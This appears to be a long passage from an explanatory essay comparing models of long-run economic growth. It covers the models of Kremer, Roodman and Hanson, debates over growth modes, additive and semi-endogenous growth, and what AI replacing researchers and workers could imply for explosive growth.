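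The predicted date, 13 November 2026, passed without incident, but the forecast had already been wrong for decades because population growth had not kept accelerating. Von Foerster and his colleagues had predicted continued acceleration only under certain conditions, listed in Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, which included avoiding nuclear war and developing an unlimited food supply. They hoped people would prevent the outcome, and proposed controlling birth rates so that people's descendants would not be "squeezed to death".

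Earlier population growth could still have been accelerating, despite the formula's failure. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Tiroler Tageszeitung's news agency that the formula matches the data exceptionally well from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the same article, thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law.

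Kremer's claim that more people produce more ideas also survives, because the part of his loop that failed was the link from higher output to more people. A population forecast doesn't settle what will happen to output either. When Roodman applied his method to population data that included the recent fall in birth rates, he got a median date of 2175 for population reaching infinity, much later than his date for output.

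The episode is still a reason to be cautious about curves that fit well. This one fitted two thousand years of data, with a stated uncertainty of only a few years, but it was badly wrong within a few decades. The stated uncertainty assumed that the formula would keep holding, which was the thing most in doubt.

### Putting chance into the growth equation

Roodman studied world output instead of population because he thought it better indicated the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that they are too unreliable to support much of a conclusion.

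Most earlier work fitted a smooth curve to such data and treated each point's distance from the curve as an error. This leaves out the effect of a shock on later growth. If a plague kills a third of the population, the next century starts with fewer people to have ideas, so growth is slower then too. An early invention makes later growth faster.

Kremer's method handled part of this problem by starting each interval from the actual population. But it gave each interval a single independent error, regardless of the interval's length. If each five-year period has its own shock, the first shock changes growth in the second period, so two five-year steps don't combine into the ten-year step that the method assumes. This inconsistency matters for Roodman's data because the first two points are 5,000 years apart and the last two are only nine years apart.

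He has also argued more generally that any curve plus an error term can fit history if nobody specifies how the errors behave. Even the outline of the Manhattan skyline would fit, because the error term would absorb every difference between it and the data. A curve becomes testable only when its author makes an assumption about the errors, such as that they are independent of each other. If the errors then turn out high for a whole century and low for decades afterwards, the model is wrong.

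He therefore put the randomness into the growth equation itself:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

dY is the change in output over a very short time dt. The term with s is the familiar accelerating growth, written as an amount instead of a percentage. The term with δ allows for steady losses, as when tools wear out or people forget skills. In the last term, dW is a random shock and σ sets the typical size of the shocks, which grow with the economy. The form of this term makes the equation solvable, but he concedes that it may misstate how random history was.

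The equation is easier to follow when written in terms of X = Y^(−B), which generalizes 1/P from Kremer's model. Without shocks or losses, X falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero and output becomes infinite. With shocks, X fluctuates as it falls, so the date when it reaches zero is uncertain. Mathematicians had already solved this equation for X, and financial economists use a version of it to model interest rates. The solution gives the probability of any later level of output, given today's level.

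To fit the model, Roodman calculated how probable each figure in the series was, given the one before it. He then chose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the series most probable. He gave the oldest figures about a third as much weight as modern ones. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 47%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time.

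He then used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories from 10,000 BCE. In one of the first twenty, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE. So even if growth follows a single accelerating trend, luck can move the date of a takeoff by thousands of years. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

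He also varied the data to see how much the results depended on them:

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with ancient output up to 63% lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with ancient output up to 2.7 times higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Starting in 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Starting in 1 million BCE, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
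| Preferred series stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

B stays well above zero in every row, so the finding that growth has sped up with size doesn't depend on one version of the data. The projected dates for reaching infinity are less reliable. With data up to 2000, the preferred series gives 2031. With data up to 2019, it gives 2047, so infinity was about thirty years away both times. The date from DeLong's series has already passed.

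The model also fits total output much better than income per person, which was nearly flat for millennia and then rose sharply. When Roodman fitted it to world income per person, B rose to 1.7 and the median simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE. Living standards apparently did not follow one accelerating trend, even if world output did.

### The curve has to bend somewhere

Infinite output is impossible, which may seem enough to reject the whole approach. Solow joked that saying a quantity will eventually exceed any bound is quite different from saying it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

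But steady exponential growth also becomes impossible if it continues long enough, and economists still use it to forecast the next decade. An impossible endpoint shows only that growth must leave the curve at some point before then. On the smooth version of Roodman's curve, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. If growth followed the curve until 2037 and then stopped, the world economy would still be almost seven times as large as it was in 2019.

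He suggests several things that could change the trend. New technologies take time to spread, while his equation assumes that they spread instantly. Production also needs energy and natural resources, and people change their behavior as circumstances change. In one of his simulations, the economy uses up natural resources faster than nature replaces them, so output takes off and then collapses. So an accelerating model doesn't have to end in infinite output, and when growth stops accelerating, output may collapse rather than level off.

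Von Foerster's curve shows that a growth trend can bend early. The population fell behind the curve at about 5.6 billion, far from any physical limit on human numbers, largely because people had smaller families. A curve may also bend late, but that possibility is no reason to expect the accelerating growth trend to do so.

### How surprising the industrial era was

Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. On a chart with both axes suitably rescaled, the farming and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line. This is the most impressive evidence for a single trend, but the test was fairly easy to pass because Roodman had fitted the model to the same data, including the industrial era. The simulated histories also varied so much that a wide range of real ones would have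 looked normal.

In a harder test, he put the model in the position of Barnett's forecaster in 1800. For each date from 1600 onwards, he fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated forward to see where actual output fell among the forecasts. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the model by then had data from the early industrial revolution.

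One result at the 95th percentile isn't very strange, since a result that high has a one-in-twenty chance, but three high results in a row are harder to dismiss. If the model were right, the percentiles would be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the chance of three particular results all landing above 90 would be one in a thousand. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past.

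Defenders of the single trend could count the three results as one surprise, caused by one long burst of invention. That may be true of history, but it contradicts the model, which assumes that shocks are independent. The more defensible claim is that growth had been speeding up as the economy got larger, and that the industrial revolution sped it up more than size alone would explain. If so, a forecaster who expected acceleration would still have underestimated nineteenth-century growth, but by less than one who expected a constant rate.

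### Growth since 1960

The same test shows the opposite problem in recent decades. Roodman's results for the years since 1990 are all low because growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have tripled over the roughly three doublings of world output since 1960, but the doubling times listed in the previous section stopped getting shorter.

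This also makes 2047 look too early. The curve reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate, so getting there in the 28 years from 2019 requires a g of about 6.5%. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. The model starts too fast because it uses the size of the economy but not its recent growth rate. Starting from 3.7% with the same B would move the date to about 2068.

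One possible reply is that the slowdown is random, since earlier accelerations also had long interruptions. In the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, which Roodman uses, world income per person was $467 in AD 1 and $453 in AD 1000. Sixty years is short by comparison. Measured in doublings of world output, however, the recent interruption is longer, because output has doubled about three times since 1960 but, in Maddison's estimates, did not double during that millennium. A model with independent shocks also fits a run of low results as poorly as it fits the earlier run of high ones.

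The other reply is that part of Kremer's feedback loop stopped working. In his model, higher output leads to more people, who have more ideas. But since the 1960s, people in most countries have had fewer children as they became richer. If the population stops growing, c·P stays constant, so the model predicts that technology will improve at a constant rate, giving steady exponential growth instead of acceleration.

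Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slower population growth stopped the explosion that von Foerster's equation implied. He suggests that AI might restart it, because people could then buy machines to do research instead of waiting for more researchers to be born and educated. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

These replies support quite different forecasts. If the slowdown is random, growth should eventually speed up again without any special cause. If the loop broke, growth will speed up only if something repairs it, and a forecaster can't learn from past output figures whether AI will be able to do the work of researchers. The second reply explains more of the evidence, but accepting it removes much of the appeal of extrapolation, which was that forecasters didn't have to answer such questions.

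### What would count as on trend

If the single accelerating trend is the right one to extend, very fast future growth would be continuous under Barnett's definition. Economists who write about AI often define explosive growth as world output rising by 30% a year or more. With B at 0.55, growth reaches 30% about six years before the curve reaches infinity. That would be around 2041 with Roodman's median date, or around 2062 for a curve that starts from the actual growth of 2000 to 2019. Either would fit the trend, while continued growth of 3% or 4% a year would depart from it and need explaining.

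The definition would still exclude some outcomes. On this curve, annual growth takes about twelve years to rise from 10% to 30%, so a jump from 4% to 30% in a single year would depart even from the accelerating trend.

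## The view that growth has come in a sequence of modes

In Kremer's and Roodman's models, growth speeds up a little every time the economy gets larger. Robin Hanson thinks that growth rates usually hold steady for a very long time and have changed only a few times, each time by a factor of a hundred or more. In his view, writing, cities, the printing press and hundreds of other inventions kept growth going but did not speed it up. If he is right, a forecaster in 1800 faced a new kind of growth replacing an old one, and could have learned little from the old one about when that would happen.

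### Fitting exponentials to two million years

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) started from Bradford DeLong's preferred estimates of world output. He measured output by the number of people it could support at a subsistence income. For the time before 10,000 BC, he replaced DeLong's figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The full series has 54 points.

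His simplest model adds up several exponential terms:

Y = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + ...

Here t is time, each T is a doubling time and each c is the size of that term at the start. A slow term can dominate for a long time if it starts much larger than the others, but a faster one eventually overtakes it. Output then grows at close to the faster rate until another term catches up.

With four terms, the model's average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Three of the terms were easy to interpret as hunting (doubling every 230,000 years), farming (every 860 years) and industry (every 15 years). The other term doubled every 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903. Hanson could not find a natural meaning for it, and it seemed to be there only because a plain sum switches between modes too abruptly to match the industrial revolution.

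He therefore tried a different way of combining the modes, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y is the new one. When a = 1, this is the plain sum. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with the new mode's weight equal to y^a/(x^a + y^a). The power a therefore determines how early the new mode starts to affect growth. Suppose y is a hundredth the size of x. If a is 2.4, the new mode's weight is about 0.002%, so growth stays at the old rate almost until the new mode catches up. If a is 0.094, the weight is already 39%, and the growth rate rises gradually over a long period.

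Three modes combined this way fit slightly better than four added together, with the same number of parameters. Hanson preferred this version.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Doublings of output it added | Speedup over the previous mode | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150 times | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250 times | 2.4 |
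| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 140 times | 0.094 |

The speedup for hunting is relative to the growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson counts this growth as an earlier mode, though he admits that it isn't obviously growth in output.

He explains the two powers by how the modes interacted. Hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labor, so farming replaced hunting and the switch was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and farms could often use industrial technology.

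"Sharp" here is relative to the earlier pace of growth, so the transition to farming was sharper than the one to industry even though it took longer. On the fitted values, farming's weight took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is only about 1% of the doubling time under hunting. The same rise takes about 430 years for industry, almost half of the doubling time under farming.

### From past transitions to the next one

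Hanson uses the earlier changes of mode as the reference class for a future one. He assumes that two quantities will resemble their past values: how many times faster a new mode grows than the old one, and how much output grows while a mode lasts.

The first quantity gives the next doubling time. Industry's fitted doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by each past speedup gives Hanson's three estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

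The date of the next mode was harder to estimate. If the industrial mode had added as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he wrote. If it added 16 doublings, as animal brains did, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

Hanson also tried counting the doublings of a mode's own term from when it becomes the largest. Industry's term becomes the largest in 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years. If industry lasts for as many doublings as farming did (7.6, or about 48 years), the next transition comes in 2067. The date is 2075 if industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting did, and 2120 if it lasts for as many as brain growth did. He concluded that, if faster modes are possible and resemble the earlier ones, a transition will probably come within the next century.

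The plain sum of exponentials gives a much vaguer answer from the same data. Its estimates for the next doubling time are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, and its dates run from 1963 to 2162. The longer doubling times come from the unexplained 58-year mode, which was only about 15 times faster than farming and only about four times slower than the mode that overtook it. The CES version has no such mode, so all its past speedups are large and similar. The precision that impressed Hanson therefore depends heavily on his choice of formula for the transitions.

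### How the forecast changed between versions

Hanson's earliest forecast from growth modes, in a June 1998 mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, was a doubling time between one month and four years (Hanson, 1998). By March 2000, in a message titled *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he expected a doubling time measured in weeks. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he put it at "days, not years". He restated the forecast for a general audience in the essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson, 2004).

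| Version | When the next mode begins | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, June 1998 | within about 50 years | one month to four years |
| Hanson, May 2000 | within the next century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Hanson, December 2000 | within the next century | days |
| Hanson, 2004 | within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |

The change from weeks to days is mostly in the wording, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days. The large change came between 1998 and 2000, when the longest doubling time he considered fell from four years to about two weeks. He had also revised the prehistoric population figures by then, but the new formula probably mattered more, because the sum of exponentials in the May 2000 paper still gives almost the same range as the 1998 message.

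Hanson published another forecast in the same month, June 1998, and the two dates differed by about a hundred years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he modeled the supply of and demand for investment, and historical trends suggested to him that fast growth was roughly a century and a half away.

### A transition that is not over

In the 2004 essay, Hanson wrote that the industrial transition "is not over yet". World output had been doubling about every 15 years, but in his model the doubling time was slowly falling toward about six years. This is why the CES version has industry overtaking farming only in 2020, about two centuries after the industrial revolution.

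The date is odd if "farming" and "industry" have their usual meanings. Hanson acknowledged that much of today's non-farming economy would have to belong to the old mode. He suggested the new mode might really be organized science. In 1750, world output took around a century to double, while the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then.

The remark can also be tested, because the fitted values imply world growth of about 5% a year in 2000, 5.5% in 2020 and 6% in 2040, eventually rising to more than 11%. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 was only about 3.7% a year. Some of the gap may come from the way DeLong's preferred series values new goods, but the model also requires growth to speed up, and it has not done so.

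If industry's doubling time is the 15 years that Hanson observed rather than six, industry grew about 60 times faster than farming, not 140, and the forecast for the next mode changes too. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* quotes a later paper in which Hanson uses this lower figure. He expects a speedup of 60 to 250 times, which would take the economy from doubling every 15 years to doubling in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those speedups gives three weeks to three months. The shorter range requires a starting doubling time of about six years, which the world economy has never reached.

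### Two transitions and eight parameters

The reference class contains only two changes in human output, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as a mode. Hanson's 2004 essay goes back further, to the expansion of the universe, which will double distances every ten billion years. The largest brains grew about 300 times faster than that, which fits his pattern of speedups. But the universe has barely completed one doubling, so it doesn't fit his other pattern, in which each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings.

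One of the two human transitions, from hunting to farming, also depends on very poor data. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, so the hunting mode is close to a line through three points. Ege Erdil, who forecasts AI progress, notes in *Phase transitions and AGI* that the hunting phase could have been ten times shorter, starting around 200,000 BC. If hunters doubled their numbers ten times faster than Hanson estimated, farming was only about 25 times faster than hunting. A similar speedup now would give a doubling time of three months instead of two weeks.

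The models are also flexible. The sum has eight parameters, a size and a doubling time for each of its four terms. The CES version also has eight: three sizes, three doubling times and two powers. The hyperbola, which fit much worse, has about three, and Roodman's model has four. With 54 data points, many of them close together in recent centuries, a model with eight parameters can match a couple of bends in a curve without showing much about what caused them.

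Taken literally, the model also implies, as Roodman points out, that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. At Hanson's fitted rate, the farming economy of that time would have supported only a fraction of a person, a decimal with more than 600 zeros after the point. Hanson offers a more plausible interpretation, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That explains why modes start when they do, but nobody can identify the next threshold before the economy crosses it.

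Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth from 1900 to 2000. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put industry's takeover in about 2060. Both forecasts were far better than assuming that output would keep doubling every 40 years, as it had just before 1900 in Christiano's list. That assumption would have given less than sixfold growth.

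This is a real success, but the transition to industry was well under way by 1900. A forecaster using data up to 1700 would have had almost no data for estimating an industrial term. Hanson also chose this kind of model after seeing the twentieth century. The test is therefore good evidence that his approach can follow a transition that has started, but little evidence about whether it can predict one that hasn't.

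Erdil used the same two past modes but gave more weight to how few they are. He assumed that a mode has a constant but unknown chance of ending with each doubling of output. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming about 7.5, while industry had lasted about 10 when he wrote. From these numbers he estimated about a 14% chance that the industrial mode would end within the next two doublings. A rougher calculation, which assumes a 10% chance of ending per doubling, gives a median of seven more doublings, or about 140 years at 20 years each.

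*Flexible Law Wins*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, instead describes the next transition as "already overdue". That would follow if each mode ended after eight or nine doublings. If modes end at random, as Erdil assumed, a long-lasting mode is evidence that modes tend to last longer, so the next transition should seem further away. Only two modes have been completed, which is too few to show which assumption is right.

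Erdil did not think history alone should settle the date. Moving from 14% to even odds would require evidence about six times as likely if a transition is near as if it is not. When he wrote, he thought AI progress was much weaker evidence than that.

### Would modes or a single curve have predicted better?

Over a long enough period, Hanson's modes look much like a single accelerating trend. In the CES version, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate doubled 7.9 times between hunting and farming. Output then doubled 7.6 times during the farming mode, and the growth rate doubled 7.2 times between farming and industry. If the growth rate followed g = s·y^B, B would be about 0.9. Roodman observes that an endless series of such modes would reach infinity in finite time, even though growth within each mode is exponential. The two views differ on whether the growth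 rate rises in steps or smoothly, and on how wide the steps are.

A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* asked Erdil why he preferred separate phases to a single power-law curve. Erdil replied that the evidence for phases came more from general history than from output figures. Many social changes arrived with industry, including the move to cities, falling birth rates, less authoritarian government and more relaxed attitudes to sex. Farming had brought a similar set of changes. Erdil thought this made it clear that "something discontinuous" was happening.

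The shift to cities and smaller families during the industrial revolution is weaker evidence for a distinct growth mode than it looks. If higher incomes and better technology caused both changes, they would occur together whenever growth was fast, including on the steep part of a smooth curve.

Erdil's argument from geography is better. China and India had very large populations for most of history but did not grow rapidly, which fits poorly with a theory in which more people produce faster progress. A new mode that starts in one place and then spreads explains this more easily. Erdil also used the spread of industry to explain Hanson's late date of 2020, since a model of the whole world averages over countries that industrialized at very different times.

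Another commenter thought this didn't work. In Hanson's model the industrial mode grows at about 12% a year, but Britain was growing at less than 1% when its industrial revolution began. A 12% mode spreading out from Britain would have had to start by growing at 12% in Britain.

The same commenter had fitted mixtures of exponentials to historical data up to a given year and found that their forecasts for a century later were poor. Each population he studied also needed completely different parameters. He proposed a contest in which each model is refitted every hundred years, forecasts growth over the next hundred, and is scored by how much probability it gave to what happened. He expected the accelerating curve to win, even though its errors come in long runs.

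Erdil accepted that this might be true, but said it was the wrong test for his purposes because he wanted to know how well a model predicts sudden accelerations. He proposed asking instead how likely output is to grow more than eightfold in the next T years, if the latest doubling of world output took T years. He guessed that a model with phases would do better on this question, given the same number of parameters.

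He had some reason to think so. On a smooth curve with B at 0.55, Roodman's estimate, the next three doublings take about one and a half times as long as the latest one, so the answer is always no unless a lucky shock occurs.

The commenter objected that the actual answer is also almost always no, with at most one yes in the whole record. Erdil counted two, one for farming and one for industry. In Christiano's list of doublings, the answer is yes in 1000, 1570 and 1765, but all three periods run into the same industrial era, so they count as one case. The farming case depends on guesses about prehistoric populations. A test with only one or two positive cases can't distinguish between the models.

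Nobody in the exchange ran either contest. The commenter also suggested drawing random histories from Roodman's model and fitting exponential modes to them. He guessed that about ten histories would be enough to show that accelerating histories look as mode-like as the real one. If they do, the good fit of Hanson's model would not be evidence for modes.

Erdil partly changed his mind after seeing figures for British growth before 1800. He called them evidence for a smoother model and said the picture was less clear than he had thought, but he still didn't trust an accelerating curve to forecast sudden breaks. Roodman, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubted that fancy mathematics gives more insight than verbal debate when the data are so bad.

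The evidence in the exchange somewhat favors the single curve for predicting growth from one century to the next, mainly because it needs fewer parameters. Neither model has a useful record of predicting the start of a new mode.

### Judging continuity from inside a mode

If growth does come in modes, extending the current rate works well for most of history. Under farming, it would have worked for thousands of years and then failed badly when the mode ended. The forecaster would have had little warning, because steady growth looks the same whether the mode has two centuries left or ten years. Erdil estimates from past transitions that signs of a new mode appear less than half a doubling time in advance, which today means less than a decade.

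One could look for warnings of a new growth mode in small, fast-growing parts of the economy, as Hanson did with scientific journals. But he observes that such sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. Erdil points out that industry wasn't growing especially fast compared with other sectors in 1400, so even someone watching every sector would have had no reason to single it out.

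Hanson's 2004 essay describes how a new transition might look year by year if it were as gradual as the industrial one. In this scenario, world growth is 6% in 2040 and stays within its normal fluctuations in 2041, then rises to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. This rise is much more abrupt than the one on Roodman's smooth curve.

A speedup of this size would be an enormous discontinuity by the standard of the industrial mode alone, but someone who used the sequence of modes as the reference class could call it roughly on trend, since the earlier transitions suggest a speedup of this size. A steady century of growth therefore can't by itself establish what would count as continuous under Barnett's definition.

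The sequence is a weak basis for extrapolation, though. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, but that Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess if they do.

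## Extending the last century or modelling the causes of growth

Kremer, Roodman and Hanson drew on thousands of years of data. Most economists who forecast the rest of this century use data from about 1900 onwards, because earlier growth had different causes and is poorly recorded. Other researchers think no period of the past is a good guide by itself, so they ask what caused growth and whether those causes will continue. The two approaches give similar accounts of the twentieth century but can produce very different forecasts for a world in which machines do research.

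### The case for the last hundred years

Output per person in the most advanced economies, usually represented by the United States, has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. If that continues, Americans in 2100 will be a little over four times as rich as they are now. At 30% a year, the same increase would take less than six years.

Growth in total world output has slowed since the 1960s. Christiano's rounded list implies about 4.7% a year from 1960 to 1975 and 3.5% over the next 20 years. Part of the slowdown comes from the fall in population growth since 1968. That fall lowers the growth of total output by more than a percentage point, even if output per person grows as fast as before.

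Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy calls the forecast that growth will continue at roughly this pace the "standard story". In the most thorough expert survey he found, experts on average forecast that output per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, and every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the organizers had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and had not asked about extreme outcomes. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

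Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, gives reasons to treat the deep past differently. He argues that population growth used up gains in income, and that wealthy places attracted armies and tax collectors. The southern Netherlands was very prosperous in the early sixteenth century, until Spanish soldiers and heavy taxes ruined it. He also shows how much it helped to understand why techniques worked. Water power improved slowly for almost two thousand years, then quickly in the eighteenth century, when engineers began to use mathematics and careful experiments.

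If those obstacles have mostly gone, growth rates from the Middle Ages are a poor guide to growth in the 2050s. But that doesn't mean growth will stay at 2%. Mokyr sees no technological reason for it to slow, and he doubts that the recent slowdown is entirely real. He argues that official statistics were better suited to an economy of wheat and steel, and that they miss many improvements in digital goods, medicine and services. If he is right, the recent data are also less reliable than people who prefer them tend to assume.

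### Growth by addition

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as most growth models assume. TFP works roughly like a technology multiplier, as *is growth linear not exponential* explains. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of extra capital and labor from the growth of output.

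Suppose productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year. Growth is 2% in the first year, 1% after fifty years and about 0.7% after ninety. Someone expecting a constant percentage would conclude that innovation had slowed, although the yearly gain had never changed.

According to NYU Stern, where Philippon teaches, American TFP has followed a straight line for about 90 years, and the additive model beats the exponential one in every country with TFP data. Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found strong evidence for additive growth in the United States, even when their statistical method started out favoring the exponential model. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones whose growth model appears below.)

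On this view, the slowdown needs no special explanation, and growth rates will gradually fall towards zero, although living standards will keep rising by ever larger amounts.

However, the additive model also has breaks. In Philippon's 2023 version, the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A forecaster in 1800 who extended the straight line would therefore have underestimated growth in the nineteenth century. The model describes growth well between breaks, but extending the line doesn't help predict the next break.

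### Looking for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for such a warning in current data. He considers the idea that computing and AI could push growth past some threshold, after which growth would accelerate sharply. In his model, this depends on how easily information can replace other inputs to production. If it can replace them easily, productivity growth should rise as the threshold approaches, and capital's share of total income should climb towards 100%.

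By Davidson's count, Nordhaus ran seven tests of this kind on American data. Five suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth, and two suggested that it was, but too slowly for growth to explode before about 2100. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes the most direct result: productivity growth was slowing, when it would have been speeding up if explosive growth were approaching.

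Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that the change had not started by 2014, the last year of his data. They are weaker evidence about later decades, because AI could become able to replace researchers before it has much effect on national accounts. The results made Davidson think explosive growth before 2040 was less likely, but they barely changed his view of 2050 to 2100. Nordhaus called his own conclusion tentative.

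### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Knowing what has kept a trend going helps to predict when it will end. In 1995, Charles Jones proposed a model of what sustains economic growth, which economists call semi-endogenous growth. It is "endogenous" because it explains where new technology comes from, but only "semi" because long-run growth still depends on the number of researchers, which is usually determined outside the model.

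The growth rate of technology is

g = c·R^λ·A^(−φ)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. As in the modified version of Kremer's model, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many discoveries.

For g to stay constant, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^φ. This means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals φ times the growth rate of technology, so

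g = (λ/φ) × growth rate of research effort

Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 3. If research effort grows by 6% a year, technology grows by 2% a year and doubles every 35 years. After one doubling, each 1% improvement takes 2³, or eight, times as much effort. Research effort doubles three times in those 35 years, so it is also eight times as large. Technology keeps growing at 2% a year only because the number of researchers keeps growing.

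If the number of researchers stops growing, g falls because ideas still get harder to find. It reaches 0.5% after fifty years, and technology takes about 117 years to double instead of 35.

If AI systems can do the research, research effort can grow much faster than any human population. If the AI research workforce doubles every year, technology approaches a doubling every three years, even though ideas are getting harder to find as quickly as before.

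| Research effort | Growth of technology at the start | Growth later |
|---|---|---|
| grows 6% a year | 2% | 2% indefinitely |
| stops growing | 2% | 0.5% after 50 years |
| doubles every year | 2% | about 26% within ten years |

There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and others, who found that research effort had risen while research productivity had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. Davidson reports that the number of researchers grew exponentially over about 80 years while the growth rate of output per person stayed constant. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that semi-endogenous models explain the recent period of steady growth.

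This explanation weakens the standard story because it gives a reason not to extend the twentieth-century trend. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. Unless something makes up for the missing researchers, the model predicts that economic growth will fall below 2%.

Economists have had little success finding models in which steady growth doesn't depend on such a balance. Most work only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and growth explodes or dies away if the value is slightly different. Davidson discusses one exception, Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020), in which the creation of new firms spreads research money more thinly, which keeps growth steady. But the model also implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity, which is hard to believe.

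### Why growth stopped accelerating

A forecaster also needs to know why the acceleration in Kremer's and Roodman's data ended. Davidson's main explanation is that smaller families broke Kremer's feedback loop in developed countries, starting around 1880.

Growth may instead have stopped accelerating because research became much harder in the twentieth century. Davidson tried to separate the two explanations using several growth models. The models imply that growth would have kept accelerating if the population had kept rising with output, even with the observed difficulty of finding ideas. They also imply that, with smaller families, acceleration would have ended even if ideas had been much easier to find. This favors the demographic explanation, but the evidence comes from models rather than from a country that experienced one change without the other. Davidson accepts that the question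 is still open.

The answer affects how much AI could do to restart the acceleration, because extra machines would help less if growth slowed because research got harder. If Philippon is right that growth was additive all along, the fall in the percentage growth rate since the 1960s may not need a cause.

### What happens when machines can do the work

Davidson and two researchers at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, have worked out what growth models imply if AI can replace human workers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the usual threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, but measure it from the previous peak in world output so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

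Their first argument extends the semi-endogenous model. Suppose that output is Y = A·K^β, where K is capital, including any AI workers, and β measures how much output rises when capital does. Output pays for both more capital and more research. If capital and research effort both grow at n% a year, technology grows at (λ/φ)·n, so output grows at (λ/φ + β)·n. When

λ/φ + β > 1

output grows faster than the inputs it pays for. There is then more to invest, the inputs grow faster, and growth accelerates.

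The estimates by Bloom and his colleagues imply that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the American economy. Capital alone has a β of about 0.3, because human labor accounts for the other 0.7. The sum of λ/φ and β is then 0.62, so growth doesn't accelerate. If AI can replace all labor, β rises to about 1 and the sum to 1.32. Any β above 0.68 would bring the sum above 1 and make growth accelerate.

This acceleration is fairly gentle at first. In the formula g = s·y^B, a sum of 1.32 gives a B of about 0.24, less than half of Roodman's estimate for history. Output would have to grow about 17-fold for the growth rate to double. Reaching 30% growth within a few years would therefore depend mostly on how quickly people could build AI workers.

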